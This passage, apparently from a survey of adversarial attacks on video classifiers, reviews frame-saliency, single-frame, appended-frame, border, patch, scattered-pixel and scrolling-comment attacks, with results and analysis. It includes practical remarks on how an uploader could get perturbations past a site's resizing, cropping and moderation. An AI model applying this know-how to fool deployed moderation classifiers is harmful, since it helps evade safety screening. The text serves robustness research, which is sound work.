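| 0 (no attack) | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.005 | 25.7% (11) | 25.3% (2.44) | 3.8% (2.94) |
| 0.015 | 23.6% (11) | 22.1% (2.23) | 0.8% (2.37) |
| 0.025 | 17.8% (11) | 15.8% (2.55) | 0.2% (2.15) |
| 0.035 | 12.9% (11) | 11.1% (2.75) | 0.1% (2.07) |

Altering two or three frames was as effective as altering all 11. At ε = 0.005, the refreshed attack needed slightly more frames on average than the plain iterative one, but that average includes only successful attacks, and the refreshed attack also succeeded on harder stacks where the plain one failed.

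The one-shot attack has most of its effect at the smallest ε and gains only 13 points when ε grows sevenfold. One explanation in the paper is that many stacks lie close to a boundary between labels and the rest lie far from it, but the refreshed attack provides evidence against this. At ε = 0.005 it fooled most of the stacks that had survived the one-shot attack, so those stacks could also be pushed to a wrong label within that limit, and the single step had failed to do so.

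Averaged over all values of ε, nearly 60% of the iterative attack's successes and over 40% of the refreshed attack's successes altered only one frame. Both attacks alter their first frame in the same way, so the shares differ only because the refreshed attack succeeds more often overall. Either share implies that altering one frame was enough to fool the classifier on roughly two in five of the stacks it had labelled correctly.

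The results also hold for whole videos. At ε = 0.005, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 29.4% for the one-shot attack, 28.9% for the iterative attack and 3.9% for the iterative attack with refreshed gradients. The two iterative attacks went through the stacks in order and stopped once the video's averaged label was wrong, so they often left later stacks unperturbed.

### Why refreshing helps, and why it transfers poorly

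A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. Altering frame 5 changes the flow fields on either side of it, which may reverse the best direction for a pixel in frame 4 or frame 6. The plain iterative attack still applies the old sign. The refreshed attack corrects this by recomputing the gradient after altering each frame, much as PGD does after each step. Refreshing can also change the ranking of the frames. On one video of rowing, the plain attack altered frames 5, 6 and 4, while the refreshed attack needed only frame 5 and then frame 4.

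Inkawhich and colleagues then tried the perturbations on separately trained classifiers that use optical flow from TV-L1 or Farneback, two conventional algorithms. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.035.

| Flow algorithm of the attacked classifier | No attack | One-shot | Refreshed | Lead of refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet 2.0 (white-box) | 74.0% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 12.8 points |
| TV-L1 | 69.6% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 6.0 points |
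| Farneback | 68.9% | 28.0% | 25.1% | 2.9 points |

At ε = 0.005, refreshing improved the attack by 22 points on FlowNet 2.0 but by only about three on each of the other classifiers. Neither attack was very effective against those classifiers.

Each refresh adapts the perturbation more closely to one flow network and one classifier. A different flow algorithm responds differently to the same noise, so some of that adaptation doesn't transfer. The refreshed attack's remaining lead may come from extra attempts rather than better gradients. In the transfer test, it checked the target's label after each frame and could stop at any of up to 11 attempts, while the one-shot attack had only one. These checks also required the attacker to query the target. The TV-L1 figures come from a favourable case, because the group had fine-tuned FlowNet 2.0 to reproduce TV-L1 flow.

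### The toolbox version and the margin of the error

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, implements frame saliency in its *art.attacks.evasion* module as a wrapper around a base attack. The user supplies the base attack, which can be FGSM, PGD or the basic iterative method (repeated small FGSM steps). It must accept a mask so that the wrapper can confine it to the selected frames. The user also specifies which axis of the input array is time. If that value is wrong, the software would rank something other than frames, such as colour channels.

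The wrapper offers the same three methods, with iterative saliency as the default. Its "one_shot" option runs the base attack on the whole clip, so it takes many steps when the base attack is PGD. A "frame saliency" result from this software is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base attack, the method and ε.

Both iterative methods stop at the first wrong label, so the altered clip may end up only just inside the wrong class. In the rowing example of Inkawhich and colleagues, the one-shot attack produced the label "breaststroke" with 97.9% confidence, while the refreshed attack stopped after two frames with "front crawl" at 49.6%. Re-encoding or resizing the video could more easily undo an error with such a small margin, so a defence may look effective against this attack because the error is easy to correct. The low frame counts also depend on the stopping rule. Altering two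 or three frames is enough to change the label, but an attacker who wants the error to survive processing might have to alter more.

### What the ranking measures

*Search-and-Attack*, a framework from Korea University, gives a mathematical reason for ranking frames by saliency. For small changes, the loss rises by approximately the gradient multiplied by the change, summed over all pixels. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest rise that frame n can contribute is

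ε · ‖∂L/∂xₙ‖₁,

where the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. An FGSM step on that frame achieves this rise. Saliency is the same sum divided by the number of pixels, so it gives the same ranking. For an invented frame of two pixels with gradients 0.3 and −0.2 and a limit of 2, the largest rise is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0.

The approximation gets worse as ε grows, so *Search-and-Attack* (2021) also tests a more direct measure, which perturbs each frame separately and records the loss. This requires a trial for every frame instead of a single gradient, and it assumes that the effects of several frames add up. The measure gave the framework's strongest results on I3D, R3D (another 3D convolutional network) and SlowFast when combined with PGD and a greedy search that builds the set of frames step by step. *Search-and-Attack* reports that attacking a small subset of frames matched or outperformed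 attacking every frame.

The assumption that effects add up is questionable. *TenAd* criticises the heuristic black-box attack of the previous section for assessing frames one at a time without comparing different subsets, and plain saliency has the same weakness. Two neighbouring frames can both have high saliency because they share a flow field, so altering the second may add little. Recomputing the gradients partly corrects for this but never restores an altered frame that turned out not to help. A newer attack by Ramesh Babu and colleagues includes a reversing strategy to keep the perturbation to a minimum.

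### The same frame in every clip

*Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) chose the frame to attack in advance for each network. It tested three 3D convolutional networks that take 32-frame clips: I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, which splits its convolutions into parts that need less computation. On 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, the attack perturbed each frame position in turn, using 30 small gradient-sign steps, and the study measured how often the predicted label changed.

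On I3D, the attack worked far better at every fourth frame from 3 to 31 than at the frames between them. On SlowFast, the weak positions were every fourth frame from 1 to 29. The ir-CSN network had no such pattern and was fairly easy to fool at any position. The table gives the fooling rates at each network's weakest position, which was frame 31 for I3D, frame 29 for SlowFast and frame 1 for ir-CSN. The limit ε is in colour levels out of 255, and the last column gives the same group's results for the l2,1 attack on these networks.

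| Network | Frame | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | l2,1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

These rates may understate the weakness, because each step was only a thirtieth of ε, or about 0.27 for ε = 8. Kinfu and Vidal found that steps of about 1.8 worked best for that limit on their own network. The comparison with the l2,1 attack is less direct, since that attack penalises the size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel.

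### Strides and shared frames

Hwang and colleagues attribute the weak positions to how each network processes its frames. The first layer of I3D applies filters that span five frames and moves them forward two frames at a time. A pooling layer then keeps every second result, so 32 frames shrink to eight time steps. In the trained network, the average sizes of the filter weights for the five frames were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the layer relies mostly on the fifth frame.

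If the filters use the usual padding, they are centred on frames 1, 3, 5 and so on, and pooling keeps the results centred on frames 1, 5, 9, up to 29. The fifth frame under each of those filters is two frames after the centre, at 3, 7, 11, up to 31, which is exactly where the attack worked best.

SlowFast has a fast pathway that reads all 32 frames and a slow pathway that reads every fourth one. Frames 1, 5, 9 and so on enter both, so a perturbation to one of them can affect the predicted label through either pathway. The early layers of ir-CSN do not skip any time steps, which fits its smaller variation in fooling rate across frame positions. At ε = 16, the fooling rate was 75.4% even at the position where ir-CSN was most robust. Its fooling rates rose near the two ends of the clip, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the network's zero padding there.

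The predicted and observed positions agree exactly, which is strong evidence for this explanation, although the group didn't test it by retraining a network with different strides. The explanation may also account for DeepSAVA's poor results on the first frame of I3D clips, since frame 1 is not one of I3D's weak positions. This is uncertain because Mu and colleagues used different clips and their own version of the network. The explanation gives no reason to expect periodic weak positions in a transformer such as TimeSformer, which cuts every frame into tokens in the same way.

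An attacker can find the weak frames without gradients. Adding random noise of up to 64 levels per pixel to 100 clips was enough to reveal the most vulnerable one. On I3D and SlowFast, noise computed for one weak frame often worked at another. Temporal shuffling, a defence covered in a later section, disrupts the fixed frame positions the attack relies on.

### Whether people notice

Hwang and colleagues tested whether viewers notice a single perturbed frame, which lasts 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second. They showed 15 people 48 altered videos, one for each combination of four originals, four values of ε and three target networks. Participants watched the original and the altered version for three seconds each, in random order with a grey screen in between, and said whether they noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, to measure how often people report a difference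 that isn't there.

Viewers reported a difference less often for the altered videos than for the identical pairs. When they saw the perturbed frame as a still image for two seconds, they detected it much more often, and the rate rose with ε. They also easily detected a flickering attack, which shifts the colour of every frame. Motion and the short exposure therefore hide noise that is visible in a still. The sample is small. A moderator who steps through a video frame by frame would also see the perturbed frame as a still, where the noise is easier to detect.

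The viewing test stopped at ε = 16, so it gives no evidence that people would overlook the noise in the group's universal version, which used ε = 32 to 64. At ε = 32, noise computed from 1,500 videos and applied at the most vulnerable frame fooled each network on more than 80% of 1,000 new videos. Training the noise on all the weak positions at once raised the rate above 90% on I3D and SlowFast with 500 videos.

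On a live stream, the attacker does not know where the clip starts, and so cannot tell which frames are weak. On I3D and SlowFast, the weak positions repeat every four frames. The attacker therefore perturbs four frames in every 32, one for each remainder (0, 1, 2 and 3) when the frame number is divided by 4, such as frames 1, 10, 19 and 24. One of the four then falls on a weak position wherever the clip starts. With noise from 1,000 videos, this attack fooled both networks on more than 70% of clips.

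### Adversarial frames after the video

In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) appended frames with the words "thanks for watching", like the title cards that end many online videos, and optimised noise on those frames only. As with a border outside the picture, the mask covers the enlarged clip and is 0 on every original frame.

In one example, the clean card left the label "bench press" unchanged, and the card with noise changed it to "surfing". The test clips had 24 frames, and adding two adversarial frames and two more frames from the original video brought the total to 28. The baseline in the table perturbs original frames instead. The perturbation size is an average over the altered frames.

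| Network, UCF101 | Fooling rate, original frames | Size | Fooling rate, appended frames | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (ResNet version) | 100% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.05 |
| CNN with LSTM | 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.02 |
| C3D | 99.5% | 0.24 | 97.3% | 0.14 |
| ResNet3D | 97.8% | 0.25 | 95.1% | 0.09 |

Appending frames needed much less noise than perturbing the original frames, for nearly the same fooling rate. The noise measurement excludes the card shown in the appended frames, which is a large change to the clip. Chen and colleagues rely on viewers taking the card for an ordinary ending. Three card designs gave similar results. The attack did worse when it had to produce a particular wrong label. On the Inception version of I3D, it succeeded 27.4% of the time, against 84.6% for noise on the original frames.

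Appending frames has a larger advantage when one perturbation is reused across videos. A universal perturbation on appended frames fooled P3D, another 3D convolutional network, on 98.4% of UCF101 clips, compared with 20.7% for one on original frames. On ResNet3D the rates were 96.6% and 45.2%. The universal noise was also about twice as large on the appended frames for these networks, so not all of the difference comes from its position. The CNN with an LSTM was an exception on HMDB51, where the fooling rate was 45.7% with appended frames and 69.6% with original ones.

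Chen and colleagues suggest that a shared card makes all videos more alike and moves them towards the boundaries between classes, so that changing them in one direction causes many of them to be misclassified. They present this as an assumption and illustrate it with a diagram. They also tested how well the noise transfers to an unseen network by computing it on five networks and applying it to the sixth. The results varied widely. The noise fooled the CNN with an LSTM on 77.6% of clips, ResNet3D on 6.4% and the Inception version of I3D on 2.0%.

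The classifiers in these experiments always read the appended frames. A site that samples eight frames from a long upload could miss a two-frame card, but the uploader can extend the card to several seconds without altering the original footage.

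## Frame-border attacks

A border placed around the picture leaves the original footage intact, as do frames appended to the end, but the border appears in every frame. Żołna and colleagues, who called the attack adversarial framing, used one border for all videos. Later attacks under the same name compute a new border for each clip and write it over the edges of the picture. Many papers cite Żołna and colleagues' attack under Michał Zając's name because he is listed first in the 2019 conference version.

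### One border for every video

Training a universal border θ means solving

minimise (1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ surrounded by θ) over θ,

where N is the number of training clips and p is the probability that the network gives to the true label yᵢ. Cross-entropy is −log p, so this raises the same loss as PGD does, but averaged over many clips. The attack of Żołna and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Surround every frame of a batch of training clips with the current border.
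2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the border's colour values.
3. Update the border with the optimiser Adam and repeat.

The border may take any colour, so the attack has no perturbation limit ε. A sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, keeps the values within the colour range, so PGD's projection step is unnecessary. Training the border on UCF101 took 60 passes through the data, but attaching the finished border to a new video takes almost no computation.

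A border of width W around a frame of h by w pixels contains 2W(h + w + 2W) pixels. For W = 4 and a 112 by 112 frame, that is 1,856 pixels, or 5,568 colour values. Every frame of every video has the same border values.

Żołna and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a still-image dataset with 1,000 classes, and a 3D ResNeXt-101 on 16-frame UCF101 clips. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the video frames 112 by 112. The table gives accuracy on data not used in training.

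| Border | ImageNet images | UCF101 clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 86.0% |
| Black, 4 pixels | 72.3% | 84.6% |
| Random noise, 4 pixels | 67.3% | 79.7% |
| Trained, 1 pixel | 10.5% | 65.8% |
| Trained, 2 pixels | 0.4% | 22.1% |
| Trained, 3 pixels | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Trained, 4 pixels | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The black border lowered the video network's accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the damage comes from the trained colours and not from the presence of a border. A 2-pixel border on a clip and a 4-pixel border on an image each cover 6.8% of the enlarged frame, but accuracy was 22.1% for the video network and 0.1% for the image network. The image border has four times as many pixels to optimise, which may explain part of the gap, but the networks and label sets also differ.

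Most of the attacked images received the label "maypole", and this usually happened again when the border was retrained from scratch. Żołna and colleagues suspect that a colourful border easily resembles a colourful object. To check that the attack didn't depend on such a class, they trained 4-pixel borders for eight randomly chosen target labels on ImageNet. On average, 99.7% of images received the target label.

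### Two kinds of per-clip border

Lo and Patel ran PGD inside a 10-pixel strip along the edges of each frame, with ε equal to the full colour range. They chose a per-clip border to save computation and strengthen the attack. Because the gradient covers the whole clip, the border can change from frame to frame. On their 40-frame clips, the attacker can therefore adjust 489,600 values, compared with 5,568 for the universal border. Five steps reduced the accuracy of a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101 from 89.0% to 1.6%, and that of a 3D Wide ResNet-50 from 88.4% to 1.0%.

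The Armory test bed also attacks each clip separately, but it specifies the border by its share of the frame's area. The target is MARS, a 3D convolutional network trained to imitate a network that takes optical flow as input. On 100 UCF101 clips, borders of 10%, 15% and 20% all reduced accuracy from 92% to zero. The true label was still among the network's top five predictions for 25% of the clips with the 10% border, and for 19% with either of the larger borders.

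### From area to thickness

Kinfu and Vidal, who used the same kind of border, say that its thickness depends on the area ratio r and the image size, but they do not print the formula. It follows from the geometry. A border of thickness b leaves an inner rectangle of H − 2b by W − 2b pixels, where W now stands for the frame's width. If the border takes up a share r of the frame,

(H − 2b)(W − 2b) = (1 − r)HW.

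Expanding the left side and collecting terms gives

4b² − 2(H + W)b + rHW = 0,

and the solution that fits inside the frame is

b = [(H + W) − √((H + W)² − 4rHW)] / 4.

For a square frame this reduces to b = H(1 − √(1 − r))/2. The table applies it to a 112 by 112 frame.

| Area ratio r | Exact thickness | Nearest whole pixel | Actual share of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.87 | 3 | 10.4% |
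| 0.15 | 4.37 | 4 | 13.8% |
| 0.20 | 5.91 | 6 | 20.3% |
| 0.325 | 9.99 | 10 | 32.5% |

The last row is Lo and Patel's border, which covers about a third of the picture. Rounding the width of a thin border can noticeably change the area it covers. Rounding 2.87 pixels down to 2, for example, would reduce the perturbed area from a nominal 10% of the frame to 7.0%.

### Why per-clip borders are stronger

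A per-clip attacker can choose any colours for a given border strip, including those of the universal border. The best per-clip border therefore raises the loss on each clip at least as much as the universal border does, although a real attack may fail to find the best one.

The closest comparison comes from still images. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 steps of PGD on a 2-pixel-wide strip over the edges of each ImageNet image and fooled both networks they tested every time. When Żołna and colleagues pasted a universal border of the same width over the edges, their ResNet-50 still classified 3.2% of images correctly.

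The experiments on video used different networks and budgets. Armory's 10% border, about 3 pixels thick, reduced accuracy to 0%, while the 3-pixel universal border reduced it to 9.5%. Lo and Patel's border was three times as thick as Armory's but reduced accuracy only to 1.6%. Their attack used five steps, which may have been too few, and Kinfu and Vidal call the attacks in that study weak. The difference between 0% and 1.6% could also be chance, because a network with a true accuracy of 1.6% would get all of 100 clips wrong about one time in five.

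These attacks do not seem to get their strength from covering the edges of the image. Żołna and colleagues trained a 1-pixel border placed around slightly shrunken images, which reduced accuracy to 33.9%. Pasting the same border over the edges of full-size images reduced accuracy to 43.8%. Training the border on shrunken images gave the attack an advantage on them, but the comparison gives no sign that hiding edge pixels helps the attacker.

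### How the edge can change the label

The direct evidence on how a border works comes from Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of how much each region of an image contributes to a class score. When Żołna and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, the heat maps highlighted the object in clean images and the border in attacked ones. The group showed only a few examples, all still images. The maps show which regions support the wrong label, but not how the border comes to outweigh the object.

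The structure of convolutional networks may explain why perturbing only the border of a frame can change the classifier's output. The receptive field of a value inside the network is the area of the input that can affect it. This area grows with every layer, so in a deep enough network even a value near the centre of the frame can depend on pixels at the edge.

Many networks average their final values over all positions, so a position at the edge of the frame counts as much as one in the middle. ResNet-type networks usually shrink the frame by a factor of 32, so a 112 by 112 frame becomes a 4 by 4 grid, with 12 of its 16 cells on the edge. As an invented example, suppose the true label scores 8 in each of the four central cells and 0 in the edge cells, for an average of 2. If the border makes a wrong label score 4 in every edge cell, and that label scores 0 in the central cells, it averages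 3 and the network chooses it. A border could therefore outweigh an action in the middle of the frame without altering it.

Repeating the border in every frame may also help the attack, because averaging over time weakens a perturbation confined to one frame. Żołna and colleagues did not test a border on only some of the frames, which would have measured this effect. *FeatureFool* (2026), a more recent black-box attack, also relies on repetition. It extracts a pattern from an I3D network and adds it to every frame, without confining it to the border.

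All the border results in this section come from convolutional networks. In a transformer such as TimeSformer, 52 of the 196 tokens in each frame touch the edge, and attention connects them to the rest of the clip. A border could therefore also change the label a transformer predicts, but these results do not show how well the attack would work.

### Borders without gradients

Croce and colleagues also attacked image networks using only their scores. Their method, Frame-RS, is a random search that starts from a border of random extreme colours. At each step, it picks a border pixel as the corner of a square and gives every border pixel inside that square the same new colour. It then queries the network and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink to single pixels as the search proceeds, and the last changes alter one colour channel at a time.

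The table gives success rates on ImageNet for borders that overwrite the edges of the image. The attacker had 10,000 queries per image to produce any wrong label and 50,000 to produce a chosen one.

| Attack | VGG, any wrong label, 2 pixels | ResNet, any wrong label, 2 pixels | VGG, chosen label, 3 pixels | ResNet, chosen label, 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with estimated gradients | 57.6% | 70.6% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
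| Frame-RS | 90.2% | 94.0% | 65.7% | 88.0% |
| White-box PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To cause any misclassification, Frame-RS needed a median of 763 queries on VGG and 588 on ResNet. Hiding the gradients therefore gives little protection if the attacker can query the network and see its scores. Croce and colleagues did not test video. A border that stays the same in every frame would have no more values to search than an image border of the same size, but each query would take more computation because the network must process a whole clip.

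An attacker who cannot query the target model has to make the border on another model and hope it transfers, and results for this are mixed. Croce and colleagues trained universal borders on VGG to produce chosen labels and applied them to ResNet, then did the reverse. The success rate was 0.0% in both directions, although the same borders worked on more than 99% of new images on the network they were trained on. Producing a chosen label with a universal border is an especially hard test. Lo and Patel made a separate border for each clip that only had to cause some error, and transferred these borders from one 3D network to five adversarially trained versions of another. Accuracy fell by 2 to 18 percentage points.

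### Visibility

A border is visible, so the uploader relies on viewers finding it harmless. Żołna and colleagues argue that theirs does not distract because it is thin and stays the same throughout the video, but they did not test this on viewers. A strip of brightly coloured noise looks unlike the black bars and decorative frames that are common in online video.

Per-clip borders are probably easier to notice because their colours can change in every frame, and viewers in Hwang and colleagues' study easily detected flicker that affected the whole picture. Lo and Patel's border would also be about 96 pixels thick on each side of a video 1,080 pixels high, which defeats the uploader's aim of keeping the picture intact.

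### Resizing and cropping

Żołna and colleagues attached their borders after resizing the frames to the network's input size. An uploader has to attach the border to the full-size video, which the site then resizes. If the site reduces the video's height from 1,080 pixels to 112, the border has to be about 39 pixels thick in the upload to be 4 pixels thick at the network's input.

Resizing also blends the border with the picture next to it. In a test on ImageNet, shrinking the framed image back to 224 by 224 pixels raised accuracy under attack from 10.5% to 56.1% for a 1-pixel border, but only from 0.1% to 1.2% for a 4-pixel one. These borders were trained without the resizing step, so an attack that included it in training might lose less of its effect.

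Cropping could disrupt the attack more, because it removes the outermost pixels. A site that resizes frames to 128 by 128 pixels and keeps the central 112 by 112 discards 8 pixels on every side, including all of a 4-pixel border. To leave 4 pixels in view, the attacker would need a 12-pixel border, which covers 34% of the resized frame. On widescreen video, a central square crop discards 44% of the width, so strips along the left and right edges never reach the network. Żołna and colleagues tested several ways of resizing but no cropping, so these figures come from geometry rather than experiments.

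A defender could also crop the border off on purpose. Cropping restores the original frame if the border was added outside the picture, but it cannot recover edge pixels that the border replaced. Removing Lo and Patel's 10-pixel border leaves the classifier only 67.5% of the frame. A universal border is easy to find because its pixels never change while the picture beside them moves, but a border that varies from frame to frame would escape that check.

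An attacker who expects the defender to crop the video can move the perturbation inwards, so that cropping it out also removes part of the picture. The perturbation then covers part of the scene, as a patch does.

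## Masked PGD: patches, rectangles and scattered pixels

Masked PGD, a standard way to compute a patch inside the picture, comes from research on still images. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, credits a 2017 paper by Melis and colleagues with confining PGD to a box. Xu (2023) writes in *PatchZero* that local patches attract interest because whole-image perturbations are difficult to reproduce in the physical world. On video, a patch covering a tenth of the frame cut the accuracy of Armory's test network from 92% to 2%.

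### The update step by step

Kinfu and Vidal set the patch size with an area ratio r, the share of the frame that the patch covers. They multiply the frame's height H and width W by √r to get the patch's dimensions, so its area is √r · H × √r · W = r · HW.

1. Draw a random position for the patch's top-left corner, leaving room for the whole patch.
2. Set the mask M to 1 inside the patch and to 0 everywhere else.
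3. Run PGD on the clip, multiplying the sign of the gradient by M at every step so that nothing outside the patch changes.

In symbols, each PGD step is

δᵢ₊₁ = Π( δᵢ + α · M ⊙ sign(∇ₓ L(F(X + δᵢ), y)) ).

If the attack starts from random noise instead of the clean clip, the mask must also apply to that noise. For r = 0.10 and a 112 by 112 frame, √r is about 0.316, so each side of the patch is 35.4 pixels long. The table lists the sizes for the three ratios Armory uses.

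| Area ratio r | Exact side | Nearest whole pixel | Actual share of the frame | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35.4 | 35 | 9.8% | 6,084 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 43 | 14.7% | 4,900 |
| 0.20 | 50.1 | 50 | 19.9% | 3,969 |

The patch has the same proportions as the frame. In an upload of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a ratio of 0.10 gives a rectangle of about 607 by 342 pixels.

Unlike a mask that selects a few frames, a patch doesn't reduce computation, because the classifier still has to process the whole clip to compute the gradient within the patch.

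### Where the patch goes

The rectangular occlusion attack, which Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik designed for still images, searches for the rectangle position with the highest loss and runs PGD there. Lo and Patel extended it to video in 2020 by placing a 30×30-pixel rectangle, 7.2% of the frame's area, in each of a clip's 40 frames. Instead of searching, they chose a new random position for every frame.

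Testing every position would have taken 275,560 runs of the classifier, because a 30 by 30 rectangle has 6,889 possible positions in each of the 40 frames. The attack itself takes only five PGD steps. Testing every tenth position in each direction reduces the search to 3,240 runs, or to 81 if the rectangle stays in the same place throughout the clip. A search is therefore practical for an attacker with a stationary patch, and results with random positions probably understate how effective a rectangle can be.

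When the rectangle is placed at random, its coverage of a given pixel varies more if all frames share one position than if each frame gets its own. A 30 by 30 rectangle covers the pixel at the centre of the frame in 13% of draws. If all 40 frames share one draw, the rectangle covers that pixel either throughout the clip or not at all. With a new draw for each frame, it almost certainly covers the pixel at some point, but on average in only about five of the 40 frames.

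Whether the mask is fixed or redrawn for each frame also affects what the network's filters receive. C3D's filters span three frames, so a stationary patch can fill a filter's entire input. Two rectangles drawn at random for successive frames overlap in only about a third of cases, so a filter over a jumping patch usually receives clean pixels from at least one of its frames. But a patch that keeps appearing and disappearing creates strong false motion, so it isn't obvious which version is stronger. Kinfu and Vidal's definition doesn't specify which to use, and the PGD attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts either one mask for all frames or a separate mask for each. Two results for "masked PGD" with the same r may therefore come from different attacks.

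### How far each pixel may move

Lo and Patel set ε to the full colour range for their rectangle. A pixel value v can then rise by 255 − v or fall by v, an average of 127.5 levels. Because the rectangle covers only 7% of the frame, this allows an average change of about 9 levels per pixel over the whole frame. Their PGD attack on the full clip had a limit of 4 levels. If the gradient were equally large everywhere and the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the rectangle could raise the loss about twice as much as the full-clip attack. Real networks are far from linear over changes this large, so the calculation shows only why a small area can be enough. With ε = 8, the same rectangle would allow an average change of only 0.6 levels over the frame.

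A large ε also needs large steps. *MultAV* (Lo and Patel, 2021) gives a step size of 70 levels for the rectangle, again with five steps. A value that starts at one end of the colour range needs four such steps to reach the other, which leaves one step for any correction. Kinfu and Vidal's step-size rule doesn't cover this case, because they derived it for unmasked PGD with ε no larger than 12.

*MultAV* also introduced a version of these attacks that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. Each step multiplies or divides a value by a fixed factor, and the limit applies to the ratio between the new value and the original. With the ratio limit of 3.55 that Lo and Patel used for borders and scattered pixels, a value of 40 can range from 11 to 142. A value of 0 cannot change, so a multiplicative patch keeps the dark parts of the scene dark.

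### Scattered pixels

For their salt-and-pepper attack, Lo and Patel chose 100 random pixels in each frame and ran PGD on those pixels alone, again with the full colour range and five steps. The attack is named after a type of image noise that looks like scattered grains. They based it on the one-pixel attack on still images, but replaced that attack's evolutionary search with a random choice to save computation. Choosing the pixels with the largest gradients would probably make the attack stronger.

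The attack has an l0 budget of 100 pixels in each 112 by 112 frame, or 0.8% of the frame. Over a 40-frame clip, the attacker can adjust 12,000 colour values, compared with 108,000 for the rectangle.

The rectangular and scattered masks differ most in how many of an altered pixel's neighbours are also altered. In a 30 by 30 rectangle, 87% of the pixels have altered pixels on all eight sides. Among 100 scattered pixels, only about 6% touch another altered pixel. A 3×3 filter placed on a scattered pixel therefore usually receives one altered value and eight clean ones per channel. Inside the rectangle, the attacker controls all nine values and can draw edges, textures and larger shapes that resemble part of an object.

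Deeper layers preserve this difference. In the final 4 by 4 grid of a ResNet-type network, each cell corresponds to 28 by 28 pixels of the input. The rectangle is slightly larger than this area and can dominate one or a few cells. The scattered pixels average about six per cell, so they slightly disturb the whole grid. The rectangle also hides what is behind it, such as a hand or a ball, while 100 isolated pixels hide almost nothing.

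Scattered pixels therefore have more in common with faint noise over the full clip than with a patch. Consistent with this, Lo and Patel found that training on faint noise protected their network well against scattered pixels but hardly at all against rectangles. However, the rectangle has nine times as many pixels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape. A test with 900 scattered pixels would isolate it. In *MultAV*, they also found that multiplying and adding produce much the same noise when the altered pixels are isolated, but visibly different noise in the other attacks.

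Changes to isolated pixels are hard to deliver in an uploaded video. When a site shrinks a square frame 1,080 pixels high to 112, each pixel at the network's input combines about 93 pixels of the upload. The uploader has to recolour a block of roughly 10 by 10 pixels, aligned with the site's resizing grid, to control one input pixel. The viewer would see 100 small coloured squares in new places in every frame.

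### Scrolling comments

On some video sites, viewers' comments scroll across the picture from right to left. Chen, Wei and colleagues used such comments as a black-box attack in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (2022). Their attack keeps the comments white and optimises the mask, whereas masked PGD usually fixes the mask and optimises the colours inside it.

An image-captioning network first writes a description of the opening frame, which serves as the text. The attacker then has to choose three numbers for each of four comments: the horizontal position, the vertical position and the opacity, which ranges from about half to full. The comments move one pixel to the left in each frame, so these 12 numbers determine the entire perturbation. For a comment of opacity a, between 0 and 1, a pixel of value x becomes

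255a + (1 − a)x.

At half opacity, a pixel of value 100 becomes about 178.

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses where to place the comments. It samples 500 placements at a time, queries the classifier with each, and adjusts its choices towards those with the highest reward. The reward is log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true label, minus a small penalty when comments overlap. An attack succeeds only if it changes the predicted label without any overlap. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of comments on C3D, the fooling rate rose from 68.3% with two comments to 79.2% with four, then fell to 73.3% with six because overlaps became harder to avoid.

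The two baselines were a single white square, whose position and opacity a similar agent chose, and comments in random places. The random baseline had as many attempts as the trained agent used queries. Every network had labelled the 16-frame clips correctly before the attack. In the table, I3D-Slow is the slow pathway of SlowFast, and the query counts are averages.

| Dataset and network | Square: fooling rate | Square: queries | Comments: fooling rate | Comments: queries | Random comments: fooling rate |
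|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, C3D | 73.3% | 7,299 | 90.1% | 4,273 | 68.8% |
| UCF101, CNN with LSTM | 97.4% | 1,166 | 99.5% | 1,673 | 97.4% |
| UCF101, I3D-Slow | 92.1% | 2,480 | 96.5% | 1,673 | 89.6% |
| HMDB51, C3D | 92.2% | 2,500 | 91.2% | 3,122 | 83.3% |
| HMDB51, CNN with LSTM | 96.9% | 1,250 | 99.0% | 980 | 93.9% |
| HMDB51, I3D-Slow | 100% | 760 | 99.0% | 949 | 98.0% |

The paper concludes that comments fool the networks more often than the square and with fewer queries. In the table, comments have the higher fooling rate in four of the six comparisons and need fewer queries in three. The table gives the same count, 1,673, for two networks, which may be a misprint. The clearest advantage of the comments is that they hide less of the video, 4.8% to 7.5% compared with 11.5% to 16.9% for the square.

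Training the agent matters much less than the overall fooling rates suggest. For I3D-Slow on HMDB51, the attack succeeded after an average of 949 queries, or about two batches, so the agent had little chance to learn, and random placement did almost as well. Learning gave a large benefit only for C3D on UCF101, where the fooling rate was 90.1% with the trained agent and 68.8% with random placement.

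C3D was also the most accurate of the three networks on clean videos. On HMDB51, the CNN with an LSTM labelled only 37% of clean videos correctly, and I3D-Slow only 35%. Even when such weak networks get a clip right, they may do so by a narrow margin, which would make them easy to fool with white text. The rates near 100% may therefore not carry over to stronger classifiers, but the results are still good evidence that covering a few well-chosen places can change a label without optimised colours.

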